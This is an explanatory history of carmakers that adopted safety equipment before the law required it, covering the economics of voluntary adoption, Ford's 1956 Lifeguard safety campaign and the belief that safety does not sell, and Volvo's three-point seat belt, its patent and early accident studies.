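# Volvo, Mercedes and other carmakers that adopted safety features before they had to

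## Why a carmaker might add safety before it had to

Since the 1950s, several carmakers have sold safety equipment before the law required it. Ford advertised the safety of its 1956 models. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, which holds both the hips and the chest, in 1959. Mercedes-Benz began offering anti-lock brakes, which it had developed with the parts maker Bosch, in 1978. Most of this equipment now comes on every new car, often because governments eventually required it.

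The commercial reasons for adding safety features early are not obvious, because each device adds to the cost of every car that has it, yet most owners never crash badly enough to find out whether it works. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) counted only the kinds of equipment that federal standards cover. They found that this equipment added $2,428 and 239 pounds to the average 2019 car, compared with a basic 1965 model. They attributed $823, about a third of the added cost, to equipment that manufacturers had chosen to fit, and the rest to federal rules.

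Voluntary adoption means fitting a safety feature before a mandate requires it. A mandate is a legal rule that every new car must have a feature or meet a test. Without a mandate, a carmaker can sell a feature as an option, which goes only into the cars of buyers who pay extra, or as standard equipment, which comes with every car of the model. An option carries little risk for the firm, but if one buyer in twenty orders it, the other nineteen cars won't have it. Standard equipment also reaches buyers who would have refused the option, but the firm must raise the price or accept a lower profit margin.

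The line between voluntary and compulsory equipment is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Simons and colleagues drew it at the 1 September before NHTSA formally proposed a rule. If 30 percent of cars had a feature at that date and all cars had it two years later, they counted 30 percent as voluntary from then on and credited the other 70 percent to the rule. This method can undercount voluntary equipment because it assumes adoption would have stayed at 30 percent without the rule, which is hard to believe of a feature that was already spreading. It can also overcount it, because it treats whatever firms did in expectation of a proposal as voluntary. By this method, voluntary equipment made up about 44 percent of the cost of safety technology in US cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019, and 37 percent of the benefits. It produced roughly $14 of benefit per dollar, compared with $19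 for the equipment credited to the rules.

Engineers distinguish crash avoidance, which brakes and steering help with, from crashworthiness, which is the protection that belts, airbags and a body that absorbs energy as it crumples give people once a crash has begun. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the airbag, recounts that before the 1950s American safety officials gave most of their attention to drivers and roads. Doctors and crash researchers then began to argue for studying the causes of injuries as well as the causes of accidents. Two public health physicians, James Goddard and William Haddon, argued that the harm comes from a "second collision", in which the occupant strikes the inside of the car. They also preferred devices that work without the occupant doing anything, because public health agencies had long found that measures depending on people's continued cooperation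 did less good.

A carmaker can promise more about how well its cars protect people in a crash than about how well they prevent one. A National Academies committee pointed out in *Shopping for Safety* (1996) that drivers of sports cars die at high rates even though their cars brake and handle unusually well. How people drive affects the chance of a crash more than the car does, but once a crash has begun, the car's weight, structure and belts matter far more.

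### Why a market may supply too little safety

People differ in how much they will pay to reduce a risk, so a low level of safety does not by itself show that a market has failed. Savage (2021), in *Economics of Transportation Safety*, sees nothing wrong with safe, expensive products selling alongside cheaper and riskier ones, provided that buyers understand the risks and bear the full consequences. He argues for intervention because buyers often do neither.

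Buyers can judge a car's price and speed on a test drive, but they have trouble judging its safety, which becomes apparent only in rare events. Even in 1996, when American buyers had had official crash-test results for well over a decade, the National Academies committee found the information hard to use. Testers crashed a single example of each model, concentrated on frontal impacts, and produced scores that buyers could compare only among cars of similar weight. *Using Safety Labels to Make Cars Safer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that a very small car with five stars might protect its occupants much less well than a lower-rated large car if the two collided. Savage makes an argument about bus companies, airlines and other carriers that also applies to cars. If customers knew nothing at all about safety, every carrier would offer a low level of it, since none could persuade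 passengers that a higher fare bought more safety.

People also tend to underrate their own risk. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), writing in *Auto Safety Regulation* when fewer than 20 percent of American car occupants used seat belts, drew on a 1979 survey that asked 1,500 licensed drivers to estimate their odds of having any kind of accident in the next year. The true average was one in ten. According to Nishida (1996), in *The U.S. Air Bag Regulations*, only 23 percent chose odds that high or higher, and the majority chose one in 100 or less. Any one of those drivers may have been right, but the majority cannot all have been ten times safer than average. Savage adds that nearly every trip ends safely, so experience reinforces the mistake.

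Nishida cites a 1987 calculation by Mannering and colleagues, who valued the time a driver spends fastening a seat belt over the years of owning a car at $6,442, and the reduction in risk at $5,249. On those figures, even a well-informed driver might reasonably choose not to wear a belt. The result depends heavily on the dollar value given to a few seconds, and it doesn't apply to airbags or better brakes, which take up none of the driver's time.

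Part of the benefit of safety goes to people other than the buyer. Nishida estimated that Americans who did not wear belts passed about $2.6 billion a year in medical costs on to everyone else through taxes and insurance premiums, about $10 per citizen. He assumed that belted and unbelted drivers have equally severe crashes, so the figure is too high if unbelted drivers crash harder. For deaths, the benefit to people outside vehicles looks small. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, and fewer than 3,000 of them were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Savage similarly rates harm to bystanders as a limited failure in private driving, poor information as a moderate one, and both misjudgement by individuals and collisions in which two drivers share the blame as substantial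 ones.

Nishida also points to the small number of large manufacturers. Until the mid-1980s, Americans who wanted an airbag and could afford one could hardly find a car that offered it. In *Vehicle Safety*, a 1968 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Carlin concluded that manufacturers did not expect safety to be profitable and that buyers had shown too little interest to persuade them otherwise. In 1966 a US Senate committee had declined to judge whether "safety doesn't sell" was true, but it found the belief widespread in the industry and blamed it for meagre spending on safety engineering. Such a belief can sustain itself, because a firm that never offers a feature doesn't find out who would have bought it.

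### Why a firm may still move first

The simplest motive is that some buyers will pay for safety. A carmaker does not need to convince the majority if a minority will cover the cost, and the National Academies committee saw signs in market surveys that a safety-conscious group of new-car buyers was growing. Boulding and Purohit (1996), in *The Price of Safety*, used a statistical method that splits the price of a car among its features. They found that the market valued anti-lock brakes and airbags much as it would if buyers were weighing a lower chance of death against money. Both features were familiar by then, but the first carmaker to offer a feature has to guess at demand before anyone can measure it.

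Reputation can help buyers who cannot assess a car's structure themselves. They can remember which company is known for safety, and may trust that name across its whole range. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, says that Mercedes and Chrysler gained substantial "halo effects" in their general marketing from adopting airbags early. His thesis grew out of work for California's air regulator, which was preparing costly rules of its own and so had some interest in evidence that carmakers cope well with regulation. Savage notes that reputation is an imperfect safeguard, because a transport company under financial strain can cut its spending on safety and keep charging for its good name until customers notice.

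Fear of lawsuits can lead a carmaker to add a safety feature or to avoid it. If courts make manufacturers pay for injuries that a better design would have prevented, keeping the old design becomes more expensive. But manufacturers pay damages long after they choose a design, and the law does not cover every loss. A new device can also fail in new ways. Abeles lists product liability among the reasons carmakers resisted airbags, so fear of lawsuits may have delayed airbags as much as it helped them.

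A firm or an industry may also act in the hope of avoiding government regulation. In 1961, American manufacturers responded to a New York State law by announcing that all their 1962 models would have anchorages for lap belts. When Congress took up federal standards in 1966, the manufacturers proposed to write voluntary standards themselves, with an exemption from antitrust law. The offer failed, and both houses passed the bill unanimously. Albaum, who discloses that he was an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, describes a later case that went better for the industry, in which officials hinted at action on side impacts and carmakers responded with voluntary standards for side airbags.

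A company that has already paid to develop a device may instead welcome a mandate, because its rivals must then catch up quickly, while its own costs have fallen with practice. Abeles found that the cost of airbags fell dramatically as production grew, so a head start could be valuable. But American law limits this advantage, because the 1966 Act called for performance standards, which set a result and let each manufacturer choose how to achieve it. When the government required protection that worked without any action by the occupant, a carmaker could at first comply with automatic belts, which cost far less than airbags.

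Finally, some owners and engineers believed in safety. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired faces damaged by dashboards, got Walter Chrysler's attention, and the 1937 Dodge had handles and knobs that were less likely to injure people, though no regulator had asked for them. Conviction is the hardest motive to verify, because a company has good reason to claim it afterwards. Even when a decision began with an engineer's beliefs, the people who watched costs and sales still had to approve it.

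### The law and the main cases

Before 1966 the United States had no federal safety standards for cars in general. Some states began to require belts in new cars in 1961, and the large manufacturers made front lap belts standard from January 1964. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. The first standards took effect on 1 January 1968 and required lap belts at every seat and shoulder belts for the driver and the outer front passenger. The rule requiring passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part, did not cover all new cars until the 1990 model year. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars in September 1997. By 2012 a federal standard required all new cars to have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

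| Years | Firms | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1969 | US carmakers jointly | Shared patents on smog controls without royalties |
| 1956 | Ford | Advertised safety and sold belts and padded dashboards as options |
| 1959 | Volvo | Introduced the three-point belt and let rivals use the patent without payment |
| 1973–1990 | General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Chrysler | Sold airbags before the passive restraint rule took full effect |
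| From 1978 | Mercedes-Benz and Bosch | Introduced anti-lock brakes and, in 1995, stability control |
| 2008–2016 | Volvo, then most of the industry | Introduced automatic emergency braking, then pledged to make it standard |

Smog controls protect the public's lungs rather than the people in the car, but they belong in the list because the carmakers' agreement was another case of rivals sharing patents without payment.

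Four questions apply to each case: what the feature cost, how buyers responded, how it affected deaths and injuries, and how it spread to rivals. Cost estimates need care because the people who supply them usually have a stake in the outcome. Abeles found that during the long dispute over airbags, industry forecasts tended to be too high, sometimes deliberately, while those from government and campaigners were often too low. Buyers' response is easiest to measure when the feature is optional, because the take-up rate (the share of buyers who order it) reflects a choice about that feature alone. When the feature is standard, researchers can only look for its effect in the price and sales of the whole car.

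The number of lives a safety device saves depends on how well it protects people in a crash, how many cars have it, and how many people use it. To illustrate the protection in a crash, Kahane considers 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in head-on collisions in cars of 1960 design. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121 of them, three-point belts another 369, and airbags 129 more. Kahane estimates that all safety equipment together saved fewer than 1,000 lives a year until 1968. The estimate later rose from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988, chiefly because states began to require people to wear the belts already in their cars.

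Rivals can adopt a safety feature by copying it, licensing the patent, or buying the part from a supplier, such as Bosch, that sells to everyone. If they do none of these, the feature will not prevent deaths in their cars until a mandate requires them to fit it.

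## Ford's 1956 safety campaign and the belief that safety does not sell

American carmakers who believed that safety doesn't sell usually pointed to the 1956 Ford. Ford had advertised seat belts, padding and stronger door latches more heavily than any company before it. Chevrolet still outsold Ford, and within six months Ford had gone back to advertising style and power.

The fullest account of the episode is *Seat Belts* (1979), a history that Larry Ronan wrote for the US Department of Transportation. Ronan argued that the safety equipment sold well and that the industry had drawn the wrong lesson. Parts of his case are much firmer than others, because he used congressional hearings and trade statistics but also two doctoral dissertations and a book by Ralph Nader, the lawyer who became the best-known critic of General Motors (GM).

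### Belts and crash research before 1956

Nash, a smaller manufacturer, had tried belts first. In 1949 it put lap belts, which hold only the hips, in 40,000 cars. A year later, it reported that people had used only 1,000 of them. Ronan took these numbers from a 1955 magazine article and doesn't explain how Nash counted. George Romney, the president of Nash's successor, American Motors, told Congress that customers had asked dealers to take the belts out.

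But Nash had not sold the belts as safety equipment. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed, on Automobile Print Advertising* (Gringhuis, 1969) describes a billboard on which a grandmotherly woman slept in Nash's new reclining seat while a belt held her in place. Nash dropped the belts in 1950, explaining that some owners had not known about them because they lay out of sight under the seat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how buyers would have responded to a belt advertised as crash protection. Romney later seemed to agree, remarking in the 1957 model year that some innovations do better "on a second try", according to *Maintaining the Focus* (2024), the Federal Highway Administration's history of federal road safety policy.

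Many drivers at the time also thought they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, but researchers at Cornell University showed that this was wrong. Hugh DeHaven, who had studied how people survived plane crashes, led a project in which police officers and doctors recorded how each person in a wrecked car had been hurt. Its first results, in December 1954, showed that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. In a further study, *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* (1962), John Garrett, who ran the project's analysis branch, reported that 12.1 percent of people thrown from cars died, compared with 2.5 percent of those who stayed inside. Part of that gap must exist because violent crashes throw more people out.

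A. L. Haynes, Ford's safety engineer, had come from the aviation industry and started Ford's crash research in 1951. In 1955 Ford offered Cornell a large donation. John Moore, who had succeeded DeHaven, refused it because money from a single carmaker might make the results look biased, so Haynes arranged for Moore to approach Chrysler and GM. Chrysler matched Ford's offer and GM refused. Between 1955 and 1957 Ford and Chrysler gave $600,000, half of the Cornell project's budget.

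Ford also compared 81 cars with belts to 81 without, matching them by make, weight, age, type of accident and speed of impact. Belts reduced injuries of any degree by about 60 percent. The sample was small, and the few Americans who had bought belts by 1955 were probably not typical drivers, so Ronan is too generous in considering this a valid test of belts alone. In a larger 1960 study that Garrett describes, belts reduced major and fatal injuries by about 35 percent.

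Ford was right that seat belts worked, but it greatly overestimated how many lives they would save. It believed that belts in every vehicle would cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 20,000. By Garrett's figures, only about 23,700 of the 40,000 people killed each year were riding in cars, so belts would have had to save more than four in five of those riders.

GM, which sold about half of all new American cars, argued that seat belts might injure people and that customers did not want them. Charles Chayne, its vice-president for engineering, said that belts "just define where you will fold under pressure". In 1955 Howard Gandelot, GM's safety engineer, chaired a committee of the manufacturers' trade association. The committee reported that it was unethical to recommend belts until engineers knew whether they protected people or hurt them. Gandelot cited an experiment at Ohio State University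 in which researchers had dropped drugged dogs in a cage. According to one engineer, the dogs wore window-washers' belts across their stomachs. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the association never released it.

Ronan treats GM's doubts as obstruction, and the weakness of evidence like the dog experiment supports his view. But the poor quality of many belts on sale was a better reason for caution. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands and rejected two-thirds of them, some because buckles broke or stitching tore. The rejects included belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Common standards would have helped, but the trade association had opposed a project to write them, arguing that the Society of Automotive Engineers was already doing the work.

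### The Lifeguard package

Robert McNamara, later US secretary of defense, ran the Ford Division, the part of the company that made Ford-brand cars. He won approval for a safety package over the objections of older executives, who thought any mention of accidents would put buyers off. McNamara told them the government would soon act on safety if the industry did not. He also needed a selling point, because his car looked much like the previous year's, while Chevrolet had restyled its own. Ronan thinks McNamara also wanted to promote safety for its own sake, and nothing in the record rules that out.

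The package, which Ford called Lifeguard Design, had five parts. Every 1956 Ford came with door latches that resisted springing open in a crash, a mirror with a backing that held broken glass, and a steering wheel whose hub sat six inches below the rim, so the wheel would collapse slowly under the driver's chest. Lap belts were optional, as was padding for the dashboard and sun visors.

Ronan says the padding cost $16 alone and $25 with belts. The $9 difference matches the price of the belts in *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, from The Henry Ford, a museum in Dearborn, Michigan, that holds many of the company's old brochures. Elsewhere Ronan says that two front-seat belts cost about $30 installed, which is consistent with the $9 price if that bought a single belt and the dealer charged $12 to install the pair.

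Ford chose not to make seat belts standard because it thought the public knew too little about them and because it could not predict how buyers would react. Ronan calculates that five belts per car, at about $5 each, would have cost Ford $37.5 million on expected sales of more than 1.5 million cars. This assumes that Ford would not have recovered any of the cost by raising prices. Two belts per car, for the front seat only, would have cost $15 million. Still, after Nash's experience, Ford had reason to fear paying for belts that nobody would wear.

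Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. Full-page newspaper advertisements began on 18 September 1955, six days before the new cars appeared. John Moore of Cornell introduced the cars in a television special that Ford sponsored. In live television tests, a crane lifted a car off the ground by its seat belt. Ford sent its dealers brochures that compared pictures of crashed Fords and Chevrolets. One advertisement in *Parents' Magazine* read, "You'll be safer in a '56 Ford!" Ford's plan gave safety, styling and performance roughly equal weight.

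Rivals responded within weeks. GM had said it would not offer belts, but by late autumn it was selling them as an option. Gringhuis found that GM and Chrysler also put safety into their advertisements that year. Chevrolet even presented horsepower as protection, saying a quick car could give its driver "extra seconds of safety". According to Garrett, American manufacturers generally introduced stronger door locks in 1956. Buyers who wanted a safer car that year could get some of the same equipment from Ford's competitors, so it is harder to judge from Ford's sales how much buyers cared about safety.

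### Whether the campaign hurt sales

Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, slightly less than the industry's 26.6 percent. Ronan's figures on new registrations show no collapse in Ford's share either.

| Share of new US car registrations | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Motor Company | 30.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| General Motors | 50.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Chrysler | 12.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

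Ford's best year of the three was 1954, in large part because Chrysler lost more than a third of its market share between 1953 and 1954. Most of Ford's decline came in 1955, when Chrysler won some of that share back and before the campaign could have had much effect.

Calendar-year sales figures measure the campaign's effect only roughly, because the 1956 models went on sale in September 1955 and the 1957 models replaced them about a year later. In an internal review quoted by Gringhuis, Ford counted sales by model year instead. It found that the company's share did not change between the 1955 and 1956 models, while Chevrolet gained 2.8 percentage points. Ford credited Chevrolet's gain to its styling and new V-8 engine, and called its own safety campaign a success "by every means of measurement". Ford wrote the review in March 1966, when Congress was considering federal safety standards,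 so it had good reason to show that it had taken safety seriously.

Gringhuis rejects Ford's conclusion, arguing that the fair comparison is with Chevrolet, which sold cars of similar price and prestige, and that Ford clearly lost ground to it. But in the same model year GM's Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac together lost 2.7 points, almost exactly what Chevrolet gained, so Chevrolet may have won most of its new customers from other GM brands. The sales figures rule out the claim that safety drove away large numbers of buyers. But nobody knows how many people would have bought a little-changed Ford that year with ordinary advertising, so the figures can't show whether Ford would have done better or worse that way.

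The take-up rates for the options are better evidence. Ford reported in a November 1956 press release that buyers had ordered padding on 45 percent of its 1956 cars and that one buyer in seven had ordered belts. It compared these figures with the first-year rates for earlier options: 25 percent for automatic transmission in 1951, 6 percent for tinted glass in 1952 and 4 percent for power steering in 1953. The comparison favors the safety equipment, since an automatic transmission cost many times as much as the $16 padding. Ford also supplied the belts and padding at cost, which kept the price down but left it little direct profit from strong demand.

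Ronan also gives a lower take-up rate for belts, 11.2 percent, and does not explain why it differs from one in seven. Of the 1,468,730 cars that the Ford Division sold, 11.2 percent is about 164,000 and one in seven is about 210,000. Orders that Ford could not fill may account for some of the gap. McNamara told a congressional committee in the summer of 1956 that Ford had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month.

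Popular accounts vary much more widely. The Detroit Bureau, a car news site, puts the take-up rate for belts at under 2 percent, while Curbside Classic, in *1956 Ford Customline A New Flavor in an Old Wrapper*, puts it at 20 percent. Neither fits the figures Ford issued at the time. Even the lower of Ronan's two rates was well above his industry-wide estimate of 5 to 7 percent.

Both sides of the argument can also cite surveys. McNamara reported in 1957 that 14 percent of people who bought a 1956 Ford said safety was their most important reason. At the Chicago Automobile Show, 31 percent of the visitors who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their major reason. Neither survey shows how many people would have given that answer before the campaign, and neither covers people whom the advertisements put off. Some Ford officials claimed that the campaign had led to about 200,000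 more sales than expected. That is close to 14 percent of the Ford Division's sales, so they may have assumed that none of the buyers who put safety first would otherwise have bought a Ford.

People may also have told the interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. An agency had sent John Crawford, an advertising professor, to observe the public at a 1956 car show. He told Gringhuis that visitors kicked tyres and admired the styling but hardly mentioned safety. Then researchers in white coats asked them in the lobby what mattered most about the new cars, and they remembered the safety features. Crawford recalled this eleven years later, and his suspicion doesn't prove that visitors were indifferent. A buyer who chose a Ford for its looks or price might still have valued its door latches, and a survey of buyers' main reasons wouldn't show that. Later studies of what buyers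 pay for safety equipment avoid some of these problems.

### Why Ford stopped advertising safety

Chevrolet began to pull ahead of Ford in late December 1955. About a month later, Ford's top management told its publicity staff to play down safety and promote performance and styling. The new advertisements appeared in March, and by late summer Ford's advertising no longer mentioned safety. Executives gave declining sales as the reason. That is plausible even if the safety campaign did not cause the decline, since a company losing to a rival with better-looking cars would want to promote styling. Several of Ford's senior managers had also disliked the safety theme from the start.

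Nader told a different story in the 1972 edition of *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his book attacking the industry's safety record. He wrote that in December 1955 a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales to object to the campaign. Other GM executives then appealed to former colleagues who had moved to Ford, including its chairman, Ernest Breech. GM complained that talk of crashes hurt the sales of every carmaker.

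Ronan accepts this account and states as fact that GM stopped the campaign. He offers no letter or testimony from anyone involved, and Nader was hardly neutral, having sued GM for invasion of privacy after it hired a detective to investigate him. The calls would have fit GM's known views. But Nader places them in the same month that Chevrolet took the lead, so the timing cannot show whether the calls or Chevrolet's lead influenced Ford's managers.

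The shortage of buckles is a weaker explanation. It would have given Ford a reason to stop advertising belts until suppliers caught up, but Ford also stopped advertising the latches and steering wheels already in every car. The sales race with Chevrolet is the best supported of the three explanations. Pressure from GM may have helped executives who already wanted a change.

### How the episode became a maxim

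Ford gave up the advertising theme but kept the equipment. Ronan mistakenly says that it introduced no new safety features the following year. A 1957 magazine survey, cited in the Federal Highway Administration's history, lists recessed dashboard knobs, stronger door locks, better padding and a wider frame on the 1957 Fords. According to the survey, Ford had put more emphasis on safety because of the "success and public acceptance" of the 1956 features. According to *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, the Lifeguard name lasted until at least the 1959 models, though Ford publicized it much less.

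The public saw only that the advertisements had stopped. Ronan writes that industry spokesmen treated this, along with Nash's failure, as proof that customers did not care about safety. A joke that McNamara was selling safety but Chevrolet was selling cars helped the idea spread. Curbside Classic attributes the line to Henry Ford II, the company's president, while The Detroit Bureau credits it only to "some". The belief lasted well past the Senate inquiry of 1966, until companies such as Chrysler changed their minds over airbags.

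It also made others cautious. The Ad Council, which organises public service advertising, took up seat belts in the 1960s. *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), an article from the University of Illinois Archives, describes worries inside the council that a belt campaign would be as unpopular as the belts. It also says that 14 percent of Ford buyers chose the Lifeguard package and that Ford scrapped it a year later. Ford did not scrap the package, and the 14 percent figure can only refer to belts, since three of the package's five features came with every car.

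Ronan blames Ford's retreat for ten years of delay and 200,000 unnecessary deaths. He bases the death toll on Ford's forecast of 20,000 lives saved a year, which was far too high and depended on people wearing the belts. In California data cited by Garrett, about 3 percent of 54,000 vehicles in accidents had belts, and only a third of the people who had a belt available were wearing it.

The new door locks, by contrast, required nothing of the owner beyond closing the door. Garrett compared 8,606 cars from before the 1956 model year with 5,529 later ones, all from accidents that injured someone. Under similar crash conditions, front doors came open about 33 percent less often in the newer cars, and 40 percent fewer occupants were thrown out. Dangerous and fatal injuries fell by about 12 percent. He estimated that the locks were saving perhaps 800 lives a year by the early 1960s, when 40 to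 50 percent of American cars had them, and would save about 1,800 a year once every car did.

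## Volvo's three-point belt and what its open patent meant

Three years after Ford sold lap belts as an option, Volvo made a better design, the three-point belt, standard in the front seats of cars it sold in Scandinavia. It delivered the first of these cars, a PV544, to a dealer in the Swedish town of Kristianstad on 13 August 1959. Nils Bohlin, who designed the belt, had joined Volvo a year earlier from the aircraft maker Saab, where he worked on ejection seats.

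Volvo patented the three-point belt and, by its own later account, let every other carmaker use it for free. There is strong evidence that the belt works, but much less evidence of how and when Volvo made the design free to use. Rivals took years to adopt it.

### How the belt holds a body

A lap belt keeps the hips in the seat but, as Blackstock points out in a short history for the car site Jalopnik, it leaves the head and chest free. In a frontal crash, the upper body folds forward over the belt until it hits the steering wheel or dashboard.

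In 1956 the Swedish State Power Board, worried about accidents in its own vehicles, told a small team to find a way to reduce injuries. *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (Bohlin, 1981) reports that the team chose a single strap across the chest, then ran it diagonally from above the shoulder to make it more comfortable, especially for women. This diagonal belt was the most common type in Sweden and the rest of Europe until the mid-1960s. Volvo sold one as an accessory and in 1958 made it standard in its sports models.

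Volvo's accident investigators found that the diagonal belt did fairly well in most crashes but had two serious faults. It didn't hold the hips, so the body could slide forward under the strap, which engineers call submarining, and if a door burst open, the wearer could slip out of the belt and the car. Volvo Cars' company history *3-point safety belt from Volvo* (2009) adds that a relative of Gunnar Engellau, Volvo's president, had died in a crash partly because of the belt's shortcomings.

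Combining lap and upper-body straps was an old idea. *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (Bohlin, 1977) credits a Frenchman named Leveau with patenting a harness for the lap and upper body in 1903. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, the Cornell crash researcher, received an American patent for a combined belt in 1955. That patent's opening lines, quoted in Suiter Swantz IP's *Patent of the Day*, mention dentists' chairs and operating tables as well as vehicle seats.

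Griswold and DeHaven's belt held the shoulders and hips, but *Who Invented Seat Belts* notes that it buckled in the middle. Engineers call this layout a Y because the chest and lap straps meet at a buckle over the abdomen. In a crash, the chest strap can pull the buckle upward and drag the lap strap off the hip bones and into the soft organs above.

Bohlin's belt forms a V. The strap is anchored to the car's body behind one shoulder and level with it. It crosses the chest to a buckle beside the opposite hip, then turns back across the hips to the floor on the side where it started. The buckle sits below the hip joint and attaches directly to the car, so the chest strap can't pull the lap strap out of place. The chest and pelvis, the strongest parts of the body, take the load.

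The wearer could fasten the belt with one hand and tighten both parts with one adjuster. Bohlin thought a belt was pointless if people found it too awkward to wear, though he later admitted that his first adjuster was "not too easy to adjust".

### What Bohlin patented

Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958 and for an American one on 17 August 1959, four days after the Kristianstad delivery. The US Patent Office granted the American patent, number 3,043,625, on 10 July 1962.

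In his patent, *Safety belt*, Bohlin objected that existing belts with both straps passed much of the load to the back of the seat and pressed down on the wearer's spine. Even in a slow collision, he argued, the seat back could bend forward or the seat could tear loose. His belt avoided this because all three anchorages were on the floor, body or frame of the car. He did not mention buckles that press on the abdomen, the fault that Volvo stresses in its later accounts.

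The patent has two claims. The first covers a hip strap and a chest strap that form one continuous sling, with a detachable connection where they meet. The sling has one mounting at shoulder height and one on the floor at each side of the seat. The second claim adds that the sling is a single length of strap that slides through the connector. Bohlin did not claim the upper mounting as new, and the patent cites six earlier American patents, including Griswold's.

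The patent's claims cover a particular arrangement of anchorages, so other companies could still look for different ways to hold the chest and hips. Volvo's own history calls the belt "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation". Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says that someone had presented a prototype to the company before Bohlin perfected it, but doesn't name the person.

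### The evidence for the open patent

In a press release for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, Volvo (2009) said it had taken out an "open patent", meaning that anyone could use the design free. Volvo Cars (2009), a longer background paper for the same anniversary, says Volvo made the patent available to all carmakers immediately. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile from an American programme that honours inventors, instead links the decision to 1963, when three-point belts became standard in the front of every Volvo. None of the three cites a letter, licence or announcement from the time.

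The accounts also differ on what Volvo legally did with the patent. A company can abandon a patent, so that the invention belongs to everyone. It can also keep the patent and either license it without charge, perhaps on conditions, or decide not to sue. Volvo's 2009 release describes something like a free licence. The magazine *Car and Driver*, in a 2019 article quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, wrote that Volvo would not enforce the patent or charge royalties. The difference would have mattered to a rival in 1960, because a company planning to put the belt in a million cars would want more than Volvo's goodwill.

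Older records do not mention a free licence. Bohlin's papers of 1977 and 1981 omit it, although they describe how the belt developed and spread and give Volvo generous credit. An engineer addressing crash researchers may have had little reason to discuss licensing. It is harder to explain why Volvo (1999) also omitted it from a press text for the belt's fortieth anniversary, which called the belt patented and boasted that there was a little of Volvo in every car.

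None of these accounts mentions a carmaker paying Volvo for the belt or Volvo suing one over it, so Volvo probably let others use the design for free. The date and legal form of that permission are undocumented, as is the original announcement.

The usually quoted motive has even less support. In a popular meme, Volvo decided that the belt "had more value as a free life-saving tool than something to profit from". Truth or Fiction traced those words to a 2013 article by Arnold Clark, a British car dealer. The current version of the article (Arnold Clark, 2024) presents them as the dealer's own summary, next to a remark by Alan Dessell, a Volvo managing director, that releasing the patent was "visionary". Engellau ran Volvo in 1959, so Dessell was judging the decision from outside. Truth or Fiction still concluded that the free release was well documented, but all the dated accounts of the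 release it quotes are from 2009 or later.

Engellau's reasons for wanting a better belt are somewhat clearer. One was the death in his family. He also saw a commercial advantage in giving Volvo a distinct character, and Volvo Cars' background paper says safety was the obvious thing to emphasise. Either motive could have led him to share the patent.

### The study of 28,000 accidents

Few people outside Sweden had much evidence about three-point belts until *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) compared 37,511 belted and unbelted front-seat occupants of crashed Volvos. Almost every car had belts, but only 26 percent of the belts were in use. Most of the cars were one of two models, so differences between cars could not have distorted the comparison much.

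The cases came from cars under Volvo's guarantee that owners brought to dealers for repair after an accident. Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues (1973) described this arrangement in *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* and used it again for a follow-up study.

Bohlin found that unbelted people died in crashes at all speeds, while no belted person died below 60 mph. The belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90 percent, depending on the speed and the type of injury. *Value of Belts* (1968), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, gives the underlying counts. The slowest crash that killed an unbelted person was at 12 mph. Three of the 51 people who died were wearing belts, and Volvo believed all three had worn them too loosely.

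Assuming hardly anyone in the back wore a belt, roughly 23 percent of the 42,813 people in the cars were belted. If belts had made no difference, about a dozen of the dead would have been wearing them. Only three were, which is far fewer but also a small number on which to base a threshold. One more belted death, at 45 mph, would have lowered the threshold from 60 mph to 45 mph.

People who choose to wear a belt may also drive more carefully and have gentler crashes. Comparing people who crashed at similar speeds removes some but not all of this bias. Bohlin found that older people wore belts more often, and because they are also easier to injure, this could have made the belt look less effective than it was. Volvo was also evaluating its own product.

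Bohlin later found a smaller reduction in total injuries. In about 5,000 mostly severe accidents from 1974 to 1976, the belt reduced all injuries by 24 percent and serious or fatal ones by 68 percent. He thought the 1967 study had missed many bruises and strains because customers hadn't mentioned them when interviewed. A belt often turns a serious injury into a minor one, so a study that counts minor injuries will find a smaller reduction in the total.

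The 1967 study compared three-point belts with no belt, so it could not show that they were better than simpler belts. The Press noted that a British report by Grime had found little significant difference between three-point and diagonal belts. In 1976 SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, judged the difference between lap belts and three-point belts too small to justify preferring either. In an earlier review, SWOV (1975) had accepted foreign studies as reliable only if they covered enough accidents and gave their margins of error.

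Bohlin replied that the Dutch comparison included very few serious injuries and treated all three-point belts alike, although many on European roads were Y-type belts. He was defending his own design, but the objection is fair, since a poor three-point belt can cause the abdominal injuries his layout was meant to prevent.

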